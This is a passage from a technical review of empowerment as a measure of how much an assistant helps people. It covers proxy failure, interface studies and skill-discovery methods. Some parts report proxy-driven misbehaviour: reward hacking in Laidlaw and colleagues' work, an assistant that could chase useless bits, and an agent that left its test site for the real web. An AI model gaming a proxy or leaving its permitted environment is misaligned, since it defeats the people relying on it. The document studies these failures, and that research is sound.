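The rescaling works only if, when a state is split, the weights of the new states add up to the weight of the old one. Suppose a designer lists 15 versions of "door open", which differ in ways the person cannot control, and one version of "door closed". If the open versions share the original weight of 1/2, open and closed still matter equally. If the designer instead makes the reference distribution $b$ uniform over all 16 states, the value of a closed door has a standard deviation of 4 and that of an open door about 1. Choosing $b$ therefore involves a judgement about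 what matters.

Rescaling also can't remove a distinction that the person controls. If they could choose between two lamp colours as well as choose whether to open or close the door, there would be four targets instead of two. Information would rise from 1 bit to 2, and the expected reward in the theorem would rise from 0.80 to 2.06, even if the person cared only about the door and so gained nothing from choosing the lamp colour.

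A continuous space can be split into ever finer outcomes. Ollivier points out that a reward of 1 at a single point in such a space is usually worth nothing, because the chance of landing exactly on that point is zero. Dividing the reward by the weight keeps the value above zero, but it turns the rewards into infinitely sharp spikes, and few human wishes are that narrow.

### Nine bits in a centimetre

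Suppose instead that people's wishes are smooth, so that moving something slightly changes its value only slightly. A reward is 1-Lipschitz if it never changes by more than one unit per unit of distance. Ji and colleagues prove that, with such rewards, a person can have arbitrarily large influence and still have almost nothing to gain from it.

Their construction gives an agent $K$ skills. Each skill moves the agent in one step to a different target, where the agent stays, and all the targets lie within a ball of radius $\epsilon$. The later state is a target with probability $\gamma$. No two skills share a state after the start, so the information is $\gamma \log_2 K$ bits, as in Garg and colleagues' example of numbered behaviours. Any two targets are at most $2\epsilon$ apart, so the expected rewards of any two skills differ by at most $2\gamma\epsilon$.

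With 1,024 skills, a discount factor of 0.9 and a radius of 0.01, the information is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ bits, but no two skills differ in reward by more than 0.018. If distance is in metres, the person can place a cup at any of 1,024 points on a disc one centimetre in radius, with neighbouring points about half a millimetre apart. An assistant that maximises information would offer this disc rather than a choice between two spots at opposite ends of a 10-metre hall, because the hall provides only 0.9 bits, even though its two options can differ in reward by 9 units.

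With a continuum of targets in the ball the information is infinite, and the limit on the difference in reward stays where it was.

This does not contradict Theorem 4.3, which guarantees at least 3.1 units of reward for 9 bits. Under the theorem's prior, with 1,024 targets and a starting state, the difference in value between two neighbouring points has a standard deviation of about 45. The disc is worth having for someone who might care that much about half a millimetre.

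Sometimes people do care about small differences. A key has to fit its lock, and half a millimetre can matter in surgery. Smoothness is therefore another assumption about values, although for the position of a cup it is a far better one than independence.

### Uneven reward priors

Continuous space isn't needed for the bound to fail. Ji and colleagues keep a finite set of states and let the prior favour some differences over others. They write the scaled rewards $\sqrt{b}\,r$ as a Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the bound becomes

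$$J^{\Sigma} \ge \sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}\; \frac{I(Z; S_+)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest variance that the prior gives to any pattern of differences between states. With the original prior it is 1. If a world contains a pattern that nobody could care about, such as a cosmetic effect, $\lambda_{\min}$ is 0 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

Even when the guaranteed benefit is zero, the person may still benefit, since their skills may happen to control what they care about. But the actual benefit can also be zero. Ji and colleagues take the $K$ skills with $K$ separate targets, which carry $\gamma \log_2 K$ bits, and fix the total variance of the rewards so that the person has as much at stake as before. They then put all the variance in a direction at right angles to every vector $u_z$. With uniform weights, all the targets are then worth the same to any given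 person. They may all be valuable or all be worthless, but choosing between them never helps, so $J^{\Sigma} = 0$ for every $K$.

This is an ordinary situation. For example, someone who wants the hall lit and doesn't mind the colour has this kind of prior over a lamp with 1,024 colours.

### Two reliable targets or three unreliable ones

Information and reward can also rank two situations differently when every state matters equally. In Ji and colleagues' example, an agent can start in either of two states. In the first, it has two skills, each of which always reaches its own target. In the second, it has three skills, each of which reaches its own target with probability 23/30 and each of the other two targets with probability 7/60.

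Two reliable targets carry 1 bit. For the three unreliable ones, the best the agent can do is use each skill equally often, which gives

$$\log_2 3 - \left[\tfrac{23}{30}\log_2\tfrac{30}{23} + 2 \cdot \tfrac{7}{60}\log_2\tfrac{60}{7}\right] \approx 1.585 - 1.017 = 0.568 \text{ bits}$$

For the expected reward, Ji and colleagues set $b$ to be uniform over each start's own targets, so each reward has a variance of 2 in the first case and 3 in the second. The larger of two independent standard Gaussian draws averages 0.564, and the largest of three averages 0.846. A skill in the second case raises the chance of its own target by $23/30 - 7/60 = 0.65$ over the others. The expected rewards are therefore

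$$\sqrt{2} \times 0.564 \approx 0.80 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{3} \times 0.65 \times 0.846 \approx 0.95$$

So the two reliable targets have the higher information and the three unreliable ones the higher expected reward.

This comparison, however, gives the person larger rewards in the second case only because there are more targets. If both starts are in the same world and every target's reward has the same variance, the order of the rewards reverses and the two measures agree. If the three-target case is then made slightly more reliable, the measures disagree again.

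| Situation | Information | Reward, with $b$ set separately | Reward, with a standard deviation of 1 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two targets, always reached | 1.00 bit | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Three targets, reached 77% of the time | 0.57 bits | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Three targets, reached 80% of the time | 0.66 bits | 1.03 | 0.59 |

The conclusion still holds, but with a margin of about 5% in reward instead of 19%. The two measures differ because unreliability affects them differently. A skill that misses its target a fifth of the time loses reward in proportion, but the same misses leave an observer much less sure which skill the agent used. A third option can make up for the lost reward before it makes up for the lost information.

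Ruiz-Serra and colleagues looked at how often such disagreements arise by chance, using 1,000 randomly generated environments of 50 states each. In every state, eight actions led to five outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome was a possible goal, so again any outcome could matter to the person. For about 79% of pairs of states, going by the rank correlation of 0.58, the state with the higher capacity also gave the person the better average chance of attaining their goal. Capacity and goal revelation (how much the outcome reveals about the person's goal) ranked the same state highest in only 57.8% of environments. Most of the misses were small, since the state with the highest revelation ranked on average at the 98th percentile for capacity. Capacity is therefore a decent guide to which states are good when every outcome is a possible goal.

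### What the channel leaves out

However, the channel is the same in worlds where this isn't so. Choosing among the 1,024 skills that carry 9 bits is worth at least 3.1 units if the person values each target independently, but nothing if the person values all of them equally. Whether an effect is cosmetic depends on a distribution over what people value, which empowerment doesn't include. Effective empowerment reflects that distribution only indirectly, through the actions people choose.

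Some other measures of power include a distribution of reward functions, which empowerment lacks. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compares empowerment with one of these measures, POWER, which is based on the best reward an agent could obtain from a state, averaged over that distribution. In one example, two states have the same empowerment at every horizon, even though one of them lets the agent collect a reward along the way as well as a separate one later. Empowerment doesn't reflect this difference because it covers only one moment at a time. Scoring whole trajectories might fix that, but it would also count every irrelevant detail along the way. POWER counts the extra reward directly, but someone first has to choose the distribution of reward functions.

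## How closely measured influence has followed task success

The theorems assume that a person is equally likely to care about any state. Real people have narrower interests, so influence scores may not track success at the tasks they are trying to do. The main test of this with human users is in the 2022 work by Reddy and colleagues that also included the rotated mouse.

Reddy and colleagues wanted to build interfaces for people who cannot use ordinary controls, for example because of a motor impairment. The person's command $X$ is a raw signal, such as a webcam image of their eyes, which the interface turns into an action. Nobody tells the interface what each command means or what the person is trying to do. Reddy and colleagues proposed choosing the interface with the highest mutual information between $X$ and the resulting change from state $S$ to state $S'$.

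### The scrambled keyboard

That score includes the person's influence over the next state, $I(X; S' \mid S)$. Reddy and colleagues use a keyboard to explain why influence alone is not enough. If you shuffle the keys so that typing "asdf" produces "dfas", each key still produces exactly one character. For someone who uses all 26 letter keys equally often, influence is $\log_2 26 = 4.70$ bits both before and after the shuffle.

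They rely on the other part of the score, $I(S; X)$, to detect the difference, because it falls when people's commands become noisier. But the total score may not fall with it, as the example of the board of useless toggles showed.

People also don't always become noisier. A touch typist who copies a document without looking at the screen will press the same keys on either keyboard, so the score will be the same even though the text comes out wrong. Someone who has spent months on the shuffled layout will also type precisely. This is less of a problem because they can now write what they like, but the score doesn't reflect the months of relearning.

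*LIMIT* (2023) describes a similar weakness in an interface that sends information to the person. The interface has the location of a lost phone and learns signals that make the person's movements depend on that location. Someone who reliably walks away from the phone satisfies this objective just as well as someone who reliably walks towards the phone. The proposed solution again relies on the person adapting to the interface.

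### Five sets of recordings

To estimate their score from recordings, Reddy and colleagues train a network $T$ to distinguish the command a person really gave from a random one, $\bar X$. A second network, $a$, adjusts the scale. Together they maximise a lower bound on the mutual information, in nats:

$$I(X; (S, S')) \ge \mathbb{E}\big[T(X,S,S')\big] - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{e^{T(\bar X,S,S')}}{e^{a(S,S')}} + a(S,S') - 1\right]$$

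The bound is exact when $T - a$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the command's probability given the change of state to its overall probability. If the change always identifies which of eight equally common commands the person gave, the ratio is 8 and the bound reaches $\log 8$, or 3 bits. Reddy and colleagues stop training after 1,000 steps without waiting for convergence, because they only need to rank interfaces.

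They applied the estimator to more than 540,000 time steps from earlier studies, in which people used both an ordinary interface and one that learned to help them.

| Task | Person's command | Variables in the score | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing with eight on-screen buttons | Eye gaze | Which button the interface pressed | Pressing the intended button |
| Flipping a switch with a simulated robot arm | Eye gaze | Full recorded state | Closeness to the right switch |
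| Reaching for a bottle with the same arm | Eye gaze | Full recorded state | Opening the door, reaching the bottle |
| Lunar Lander, two separate datasets | Arrow keys | Craft's horizontal position | Not crashing, landing between the flags |

The average rank correlation between score and success was 0.43, and Reddy and colleagues describe the score as predictive in four of the five domains. In all five, the interface with the higher average score across participants also had the higher average success. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a meaningless score would be higher for the better of two interfaces half the time.

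The choice of variables left little room for cosmetic effects. For Lunar Lander, Reddy and colleagues manually excluded the craft's height, speed and tilt, and for typing they kept only the button. They do not say they did this to exclude cosmetic effects, but it would have excluded any that existed. The robot recordings come from *ASHA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022), which lists the positions of the arm's joints, the position and orientation of its hand, and the positions of the switches or of the bottles and door handle. None of these variables is decorative, although an arm with seven joints can move its elbow while its hand stays still, which is the closest thing to a cosmetic effect.

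However, the two papers report different sizes for the robot's state. Chen and colleagues give 48 numbers for the switch task and 37 for the bottle task, while Reddy and colleagues give 142 and 151. The larger vectors may also contain the 128 numbers that encode the person's gaze, since the bottle task has 23 listed variables and 128 plus 23 is 151. If so, the outcome would include the command itself, which would inflate the score. This is only a guess, because neither group describes the data this way.

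In the typing task, the term meant to detect noisy commands has no effect, because every attempt starts from the same state, with no button pressed, and a constant carries no information about the command. The score is therefore $I(X; S')$, which doesn't change if you shuffle the buttons. If the interface always turns a given gaze signal into the same button, the score is the entropy of the buttons pressed. An interface that presses all eight equally often scores 3 bits, even if it never presses the one the person wants. The score's correlation with accuracy was still 0.45, perhaps because the less accurate interfaces in the data overused a few buttons.

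In one of the Lunar Lander datasets, the correlation was at first strongly negative. The assistant often prevented crashes by ignoring the player's commands. This reduced the player's influence over the next moment but kept the craft flying, which gave them more influence later. When Reddy and colleagues measured influence over the end of the episode instead, the correlation became positive, and they used the same setting for the bottle task. Their explanation is convincing, but they could find the problem only because they knew the true rewards. A designer who had only the score could well have chosen the worse interface.

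### Training an interface to raise the score

Reddy and colleagues also trained interfaces on the score while people used them. In the mouse study, each of the 12 participants tried up to 30 rotations, with ten attempts at each. The first five rotations were random, and an optimisation algorithm then chose each new one using the scores so far. Participants did considerably better than with random rotations. The rank correlation between score and success was 0.87. Participants also agreed more strongly that the system improved over time (5.83 against 3.33 on a seven-point scale). They felt more in control (4.92 against 4.08), but that difference was not significant.

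This is good evidence that raising an information score can help people. One participant's comments also fit the assumption about noise. They said a rotation of 90 degrees was the hardest, while at 180 degrees they could imagine doing the opposite of what they normally did. But training could change only the angle, and the person's hand controlled the cursor at every angle, so training could not raise the score by connecting the hand to something useless.

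In the last study, the first author played Lunar Lander with hand gestures. The interface used eight adjustable numbers to turn the distances between thumb and fingertips into thruster commands. The outcome was the craft's position and orientation. After 200 attempts, the player usually avoided crashing and occasionally landed. The study had a single expert user, so it is only a demonstration.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

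More recent studies with real users have measured other things. Ellis and colleagues report which coding assistant their 18 participants preferred and how much of its code they kept, not whether people with higher empowerment scores solved more problems. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines a large set of real conversations with AI assistants for interactions that could disempower the user, but it does not measure influence in bits. Users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them, so approval is a poor substitute for directly measuring what people can do.

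The closest recent comparison of empowerment scores with task success is *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, which measures AI agents' influence through their own actions. Song and colleagues ran four language models on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic copies of websites. In three of the four areas, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. The fourth, online shopping, showed no clear relationship, possibly because the agents struggled with reasoning about prices rather than with navigating the site. The correlation across all areas pooled together was 0.39, higher than for measures that only count how varied an agent's behaviour is (−0.04 to 0.16).

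Qwen2.5-32B performed poorly on the Reddit tasks, but its empowerment score was similar to those of GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 40% of its runs it left the test site for the real web, where its actions led to many different pages unrelated to the task. Song and colleagues conclude that this inflated the score. Nobody had trained the model to raise its empowerment, so irrelevant outcomes can distort the ranking even without optimisation.

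### Random environments

Simulations allow a cleaner comparison because the researcher knows every goal and probability. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ranked the states of their 1,000 random environments separately by capacity, goal revelation, and a score that rises with the person's average chance of reaching their goal.

| Rankings compared | Rank agreement | Same state ranked first |
|---|---|---|
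| Capacity and goal revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and attainment | 0.62 | 41.8% |
| Capacity and attainment | 0.58 | Not reported |

Rank agreement here is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.75 means they agree on about 88% of pairs. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the agreement on the best state to a coin flip, but two unrelated rankings of 50 states would agree on the best one only 2% of the time.

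Agreement between capacity and goal revelation fell as the environments grew, from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. Real environments are far larger, but it is unclear how far this trend continues.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also caution that their design favours agreement between measured influence and task success. Every outcome was a possible goal, so cosmetic effects could not occur, and no interface scrambled the connection between goals and outcomes. They note that adding cosmetic effects or such an interface can reduce the corresponding agreement to zero.

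### Correlation before and after optimisation

A correlation describes the assistants, interfaces or states in the data, but training searches for a policy that the data may not include. In the earlier example of the hub with four rooms and seven toggles, over three steps, suppose the data come from four assistants that never activate the board and differ only in how many rooms they open.

| Assistant | Capacity | Goals the person can reach |
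|---|---|---|
| Opens one room | 2.00 bits | 25% |
| Opens two rooms | 2.81 bits | 50% |
| Opens three rooms | 3.32 bits | 75% |
| Opens all four rooms | 3.70 bits | 100% |
| Activates the board instead | 9.00 bits | 0% |

The rank correlation is perfect across the first four rows, but an assistant trained to maximise capacity would choose the fifth. Adding that row reduces the correlation to zero.

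*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises mathematical work on when a proxy stops tracking the true goal. The work treats the proxy as the goal plus an error and considers only the options with the highest proxy values. If extreme errors are common enough relative to extreme values of the goal, the correlation between proxy and goal among those options falls to zero or becomes negative. Empowerment seems vulnerable to this because useless effects can add bits to the measure without limit.

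Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied reward hacking in five environments, although none of their proxies was an empowerment score. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under some starting policy. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. In their traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true aim was short journeys. The trained cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway sped up while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

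The table gives the true reward before training, after training on the proxy alone, and after training with a penalty for visiting states and taking actions that were rare under the starting policy.

| Environment | Starting policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
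| Chatbot training | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

In all five environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward before optimisation, but optimising it without the penalty lowered the true reward. Adding the penalty improved the true reward in every environment, but these results use the best penalty strength for each one, which can't be identified without knowing the true reward.

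Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much a correlation can guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation under the starting policy, $\Delta$ the improvement in the true reward and $\tilde\Delta$ the improvement in the proxy, each in standard deviations. Then

$$\Delta \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's states and actions have moved from the old ones. For a given $\chi^2$, the proxy can improve by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. With $r = 0.43$, the guarantee is therefore positive only if the proxy achieves more than 90% of the largest improvement possible for that amount of change. With $r = 0.87$, 49% is enough. These figures are only a rough guide to the results of Reddy and colleagues, who calculated rank correlations between people and interfaces instead of correlations across states and actions.

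The theorem gives no guarantee for a policy that does something the starting policy never did, such as activating the board. It also assumes that the proxy is a fixed function of states and actions, but an empowerment score changes with the assistant's policy.

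## Trivial skills in trained agents, and measures that weight outcomes by distance

The assistants trained so far had few trivial effects to exploit, but skill-discovery agents have had many. These agents get no task reward and learn to behave in ways that an observer can tell apart, so they maximise nearly the same quantity as an empowerment-maximising assistant. By 2022, researchers were reporting that these agents learned behaviours that differed too little to be useful. Most remedies score how far apart two outcomes are, as well as whether they differ.

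### Learning skills without a reward

At the start of each episode, the agent draws a random code $z$. It keeps the code until the episode ends and chooses its actions with a policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$, so each code produces its own behaviour, or skill. Training raises the mutual information between the codes and the states the agent visits:

$$I(S; Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S)$$

The designer fixes the distribution of codes, so only the second term can change. A well-known method called DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", trains a discriminator $q(z \mid s)$ to guess the code from a state. It relies on the inequality

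$$I(S; Z) \ge H(Z) + \mathbb{E}[\log q(z \mid s)]$$

The agent earns $\log q(z \mid s)$ at each step, so it does best in states that give its code away.

The score reaches its maximum once every state identifies its skill, however similar the skills are, as in Garg and colleagues' example of numbered behaviours. Rho, Li and colleagues (2024) add in *Language Guided Skill Discovery* that a neural network easily separates states whose numerical values barely differ, so the learned skills often differ only very slightly.

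### Poses instead of walking

A common test is Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. *Lipschitz-Constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports that DIAYN taught it to strike different poses in place, as did DADS, a related method that learns to predict where each skill leads. The leg joint angles were enough to reveal the code, so the robot never needed to walk.

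They also measured the distance between the states at the start and end of an episode. In Ant and in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, agents trained with DIAYN or DADS changed their state less than an agent that acted at random. Training made them move less because a still body is easier to predict, so its code can be identified more reliably. On a course with hurdles, a controller built from these skills did worse the longer the skills had been trained.

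Nobody had pointed these agents towards poses. They found them by trial and error because poses were the easiest way to be distinguishable.

### Showing the discriminator only position

Researchers often dealt with this by manually restricting the discriminator's input to the robot's x and y coordinates. Poses then no longer helped the discriminator tell skills apart, so the robot had to travel. Some also hid the coordinates from the policy, which encouraged the robot to walk the same way wherever it was.

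Like any outcome variable chosen by hand, this requires somebody to know which coordinates matter. It also rules out skills unrelated to location, such as flips or turns on the spot.

With robot arms, researchers usually restrict the outcomes counted to the coordinates of the object on the table. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, call this restriction an oracle prior and found that earlier methods mostly failed to move the object without it.

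### LSD: distance in the state vector

The 2022 paper's own remedy, Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery or LSD, starts from the information objective and changes one part of it. Let $\phi$ be an encoder, and suppose the discriminator guesses the code from the encoder's displacement over an episode, $\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0)$. With a Gaussian discriminator, the objective is then, up to a constant,

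$$-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lVert z - (\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0))\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0))^\top z\big] - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lVert \phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)\rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right rewards movement in the direction given by the code, and the second penalises going far. LSD keeps the first and drops the second. On its own, the first term would let the encoder multiply a tiny movement by a million, so LSD adds a constraint:

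$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0))^\top z\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\phi(x)-\phi(y)\rVert \le \lVert x-y\rVert \text{ for all } x, y$$

The distance between two states in the encoder's space now cannot exceed the distance between their state vectors, so a high score requires a large change in the state.

LSD reverses the earlier ranking of the tiny disc and the long hall. If only the cup's final position counts, the disc carries 10 bits and the hall 1 bit. Under LSD, with codes of length 1 that average to zero, the hall scores 5 and the disc at most 0.01.

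The codes have to average to zero because, as Park and colleagues point out, the agent could otherwise collect a reward on average by running to the same distant state whatever its code, without learning different skills.

LSD covered more ground in Ant and in Humanoid, a simulated human body, than any of the earlier methods it was compared with, including those with hand-restricted coordinates. With 16 discrete skills, one Ant learned five ways of moving around, six rotations, three poses and two flips. Removing any one of the method's main components, such as the constraint, sharply reduced coverage.

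But the distance depends on the units of the state vector. Before training, Park and colleagues divided each coordinate by its standard deviation over 10,000 episodes of random behaviour. Suppose random behaviour leaves a door open 1% of the time and shows a lamp's eight colours, numbered 0 to 7, equally often. Opening the door then counts as a change of about 10 units, while going from the lamp's first colour to its last counts as about 3. The door's change is larger only because random behaviour seldom opened it.

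### CSD: distance as difficulty

When Park and colleagues ran LSD on robot arms without the oracle prior, the arm waved about without manipulating the object. This happened because the positions of the arm and the object are in the same units, and moving the arm is easier than moving the object.

Their 2023 method, Controllability-aware Skill Discovery or CSD, makes rare changes count for more. It fits a model $q(s' \mid s)$ of how the state tends to change under the agent's current behaviour, and replaces the distance in LSD's constraint with

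$$d(s, s') = (s' - \mu(s))^\top \Sigma(s)^{-1} (s' - \mu(s))$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the model's mean and covariance. Up to scaling and a constant, this is the negative log-probability of the change. If a joint typically moves by 3 units per step and a latch by 0.1, a one-unit departure from the expected position counts 900 times as much for the latch.

The model keeps learning, so the distances change during training. In a simulated kitchen, the distance for moving a sliding cabinet door was high at first and fell once the agent could open it. The same happened with the kettle and the microwave, so the agent kept moving on to things it could not yet do.

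Park and colleagues prove that the constraint turns any non-negative $d$ into the length of the shortest path between two states, where each step's length is the smaller of $d$'s values in the two directions. If a rare jump has a distance of 10, but ten easy steps of 0.5 each reach the same state, the jump counts as only 5. A change therefore counts as large only if every path to the new state is long.

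The kitchen has 13 tasks, such as opening the microwave or lifting the kettle. Each method was trained with 16 skills and scored by the number of tasks it completed at least once in 50 sampled episodes. One success in 50 is a low bar, but it was the same for every method. On average, CSD completed 10 tasks, DIAYN 4, LSD 2 and DADS 0.

Measuring distance by difficulty also helped when the outcome was already restricted by hand. In a pick-and-place task where the methods were given only the object's coordinates, CSD learned to pick up the object in all eight training runs. LSD learned to do so in three, and mostly threw the object away.

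### METRA: distance as time

Neither distance was ready for use with camera images. Pixel-by-pixel differences between images are a poor measure of how different the scenes are, and the 2023 work on CSD did not test it on pixels. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) instead uses temporal distance, the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. Renaming or rescaling the coordinates doesn't change this distance, because it depends on how the world works rather than on how states are described.

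They replace mutual information with the Wasserstein dependency measure. Mutual information compares the joint distribution of states and codes with what it would be if the two were unrelated. The Wasserstein measure makes the same comparison but asks how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. After some simplification, the objective is the same as LSD's with a different constraint:

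$$\lVert\phi(s)-\phi(s')\rVert \le 1 \quad \text{for states one step apart}$$

Checking single steps is enough, because a path of $n$ steps can then cover a distance of at most $n$.

The constraint also makes the encoder prioritize some differences over others. The earlier encoder, with 8 codes for 16 states, had no such priority, so it could drop either the door or the lamp. METRA uses its limited dimensions for the differences that take longest to cross. With two dimensions for Ant, it encodes location rather than leg pose, since most leg poses are only a few steps apart.

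In 2023, METRA was the only method tested that learned varied ways of moving from images alone in Quadruped and Humanoid. The images were 64 by 64 pixels, and Park and colleagues used a coloured floor so that the agent could work out where it was. They did not restrict the agent's inputs by hand, but a plain floor would have given it much less evidence of its location.

Measuring distance in time doesn't single out useful differences either. An open door and a closed one are one button press apart, and so are two lamp colours. The door matters because it leads to the street, but the measure reflects this only if someone goes there.

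### What mutual information was missing

In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) showed that METRA does something very close to mutual information skill learning (MISL). They disagreed with the conclusion METRA had seemed to support, that researchers should abandon mutual information.

In practice, METRA enforces its constraint only on average, so the mean squared length of a step should settle at 1. In a trained Ant it was 0.9884. With the constraint in this form, METRA's loss for the encoder is approximately a contrastive lower bound on mutual information:

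$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top z\big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{z'}\, e^{(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top z'}\Big]$$

Here $z'$ is a random code. Zheng and colleagues built a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF), which trains the encoder directly on this kind of bound. CSF roughly matched METRA in exploration and in later tasks.

However, both methods reward the agent with the first term alone. When Zheng and colleagues restored the second term to CSF's reward, so that the agent maximised the information bound itself, the agent failed to discover skills. Results were similarly bad when they replaced the inner product with other ways of scoring a code against a transition.

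An example with two equally likely codes, +1 and −1, shows why the second term matters. If $\Delta$ is how far the agent moves in its code's direction, as measured by the encoder, the full reward is $\Delta - \ln\cosh\Delta$ nats.

| Movement $\Delta$ | Reward with both terms | Reward with the first term only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 bits | 1 |
| 3 | 0.996 bits | 3 |
| 10 | 1.000 bits | 10 |

With both terms, the reward levels off at 1 bit once the code is obvious, whereas with only the first term the agent always gains by moving further. Information can therefore train the encoder well, but the reward that produced useful skills no longer measures it. Zheng and colleagues describe that reward as a lower bound on a different quantity, an information bottleneck, which subtracts the information that the encoder's displacement carries about the transition.

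SD3, a later method from *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025), rewards a skill for visiting states that other skills rarely visit, without relying on distances between states. It also adds a bonus for exploration. So far it works only with a discrete set of skills.

### Distances from language models and human labels

*Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (January 2026) treats time, difficulty and language as alternative distances within one family of methods. The language distance comes from *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (LGSD). In LGSD, a language model takes a plain-text version of each state and a user prompt, and generates a description. A second model converts the description into a vector. The distance between two states is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors, so states with the same description are at distance zero.

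Rho and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that started as far as possible from an object. In the prompt, they asked for the gap between the arm and the object until the object moved, and after that only for how far it had moved, so pointless waving did not count. Over 200 random skills, the arm moved the object 0.5 metres on average, five times as far as with the next best method. LSD, CSD and METRA moved it a little, while DIAYN and DADS did not move it.

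LGSD's prompt specified that the object mattered, and the other methods had no such hint, so part of the gain comes from this information. In another test, the prompt led the arm to manipulate only the edible items among four objects. Prompting is a more convenient way to choose an outcome variable by hand than selecting coordinates, and it can express categories that no single coordinate captures.

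*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) scores the finished skills by having a vision-language model describe videos of each one, then averaging the distance between the descriptions. Skills learned with guidance from games scored about twice as high as the strongest baseline on Ant and on the G1 robot, and 28% higher on a Franka robot arm. The paper correctly argues that skills can be distinct without being meaningful, but two useless behaviours can also have very different descriptions.

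Other recent methods ask people. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) collects labels for behaviours such as running or jumping, trains a predictor on them, and rewards skills that the predictor considers relevant. Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, ask people to mark short stretches of behaviour as bad, neutral or good, and scale METRA's distance to match. For a state $s$, let $d_0$, $d_1$ and $d_2$ be its distances in the encoder's space to the nearest bad, neutral and good examples. The weight is

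$$w(s) = \frac{0\cdot e^{-d_0} + 1\cdot e^{-d_1} + 2\cdot e^{-d_2}}{e^{-d_0} + e^{-d_1} + e^{-d_2}}$$

and the agent's reward for a step from $s$ is $w(s)\,(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top z$. A state at distances 3, 2 and 0.5 gets a weight of 1.70, while one at distances 0.5, 2 and 3 gets 0.30. The same movement therefore earns nearly six times as much near a good example.

This works if states close together in time are usually about equally desirable, as Luan and colleagues assume. It suits hazards better than cosmetic effects, because a state surrounded by neutral examples has a weight near 1, half the maximum. If someone honestly labels changes of lamp colour as neutral, a long series of them can still outscore a short useful movement. The person would have to label the changes as bad to exclude them.

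### Distance set by a reward

Bisimulation puts value into the distance itself. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to the same groups of bisimilar states with the same probabilities. A common way to turn this into a distance is

$$d(s_1, s_2) = \max_a \Big\{ |r(s_1,a) - r(s_2,a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(p(\cdot \mid s_1,a),\, p(\cdot \mid s_2,a)\big) \Big\}$$

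where $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of possible next states, measured with $d$ itself.

In the door-and-lamp example, suppose the reward is 1 for every step that starts with the door open and 0 otherwise. Each of the 16 actions sets both objects, so it leads to the same state from any starting state, and the second part of the distance is zero. States that differ only in lamp colour are therefore at distance 0, and a state with the door open is at distance 1 from a state with it closed. If the door were permanently stuck in either position, the distance between open and closed would satisfy $d = 1 + 0.9d$ with $\gamma = 0.9$, so $d = 10$. The measure thus gives more weight to a permanent difference than to a temporary one.

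Merging the states at distance 0 leaves 2 outcomes instead of 16, so the score is the same as if a designer had chosen the door alone as the outcome variable.

But someone then has to supply a reward, and empowerment was meant to avoid that need. A designer who is unsure which reward to use could treat two states as distinct whenever any candidate reward gives them different values. But if even one candidate valued each lamp colour differently, all 16 states would count as distinct again.

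Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, raise the opposite worry, that a representation built for one reward may discard what another task needs. They study the representations that skill discovery produces and, under certain conditions, obtain what they call a reward-agnostic analogue of bisimulation, which ignores features the agent cannot control and keeps all those it can. This suits an agent preparing for unknown tasks, but it also keeps inconsequential features that the agent can control, such as the lamp.

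The measure can also miss whether a door is open. Bastankhah and colleagues distinguish between how an agent represents its starting point and how it represents an outcome. In their example, the agent stands next to a door that is open half the time, whatever the agent does. As outcomes, "beside the open door" and "beside the locked door" get the same representation, because the same behaviour leads to both and so either one gives the same evidence about the agent's skill. They get different representations as starting points, because the open door gives the agent far more control over what comes next. An assistant's score depends on outcomes, so it would miss this difference until somebody's actions affected the lock.

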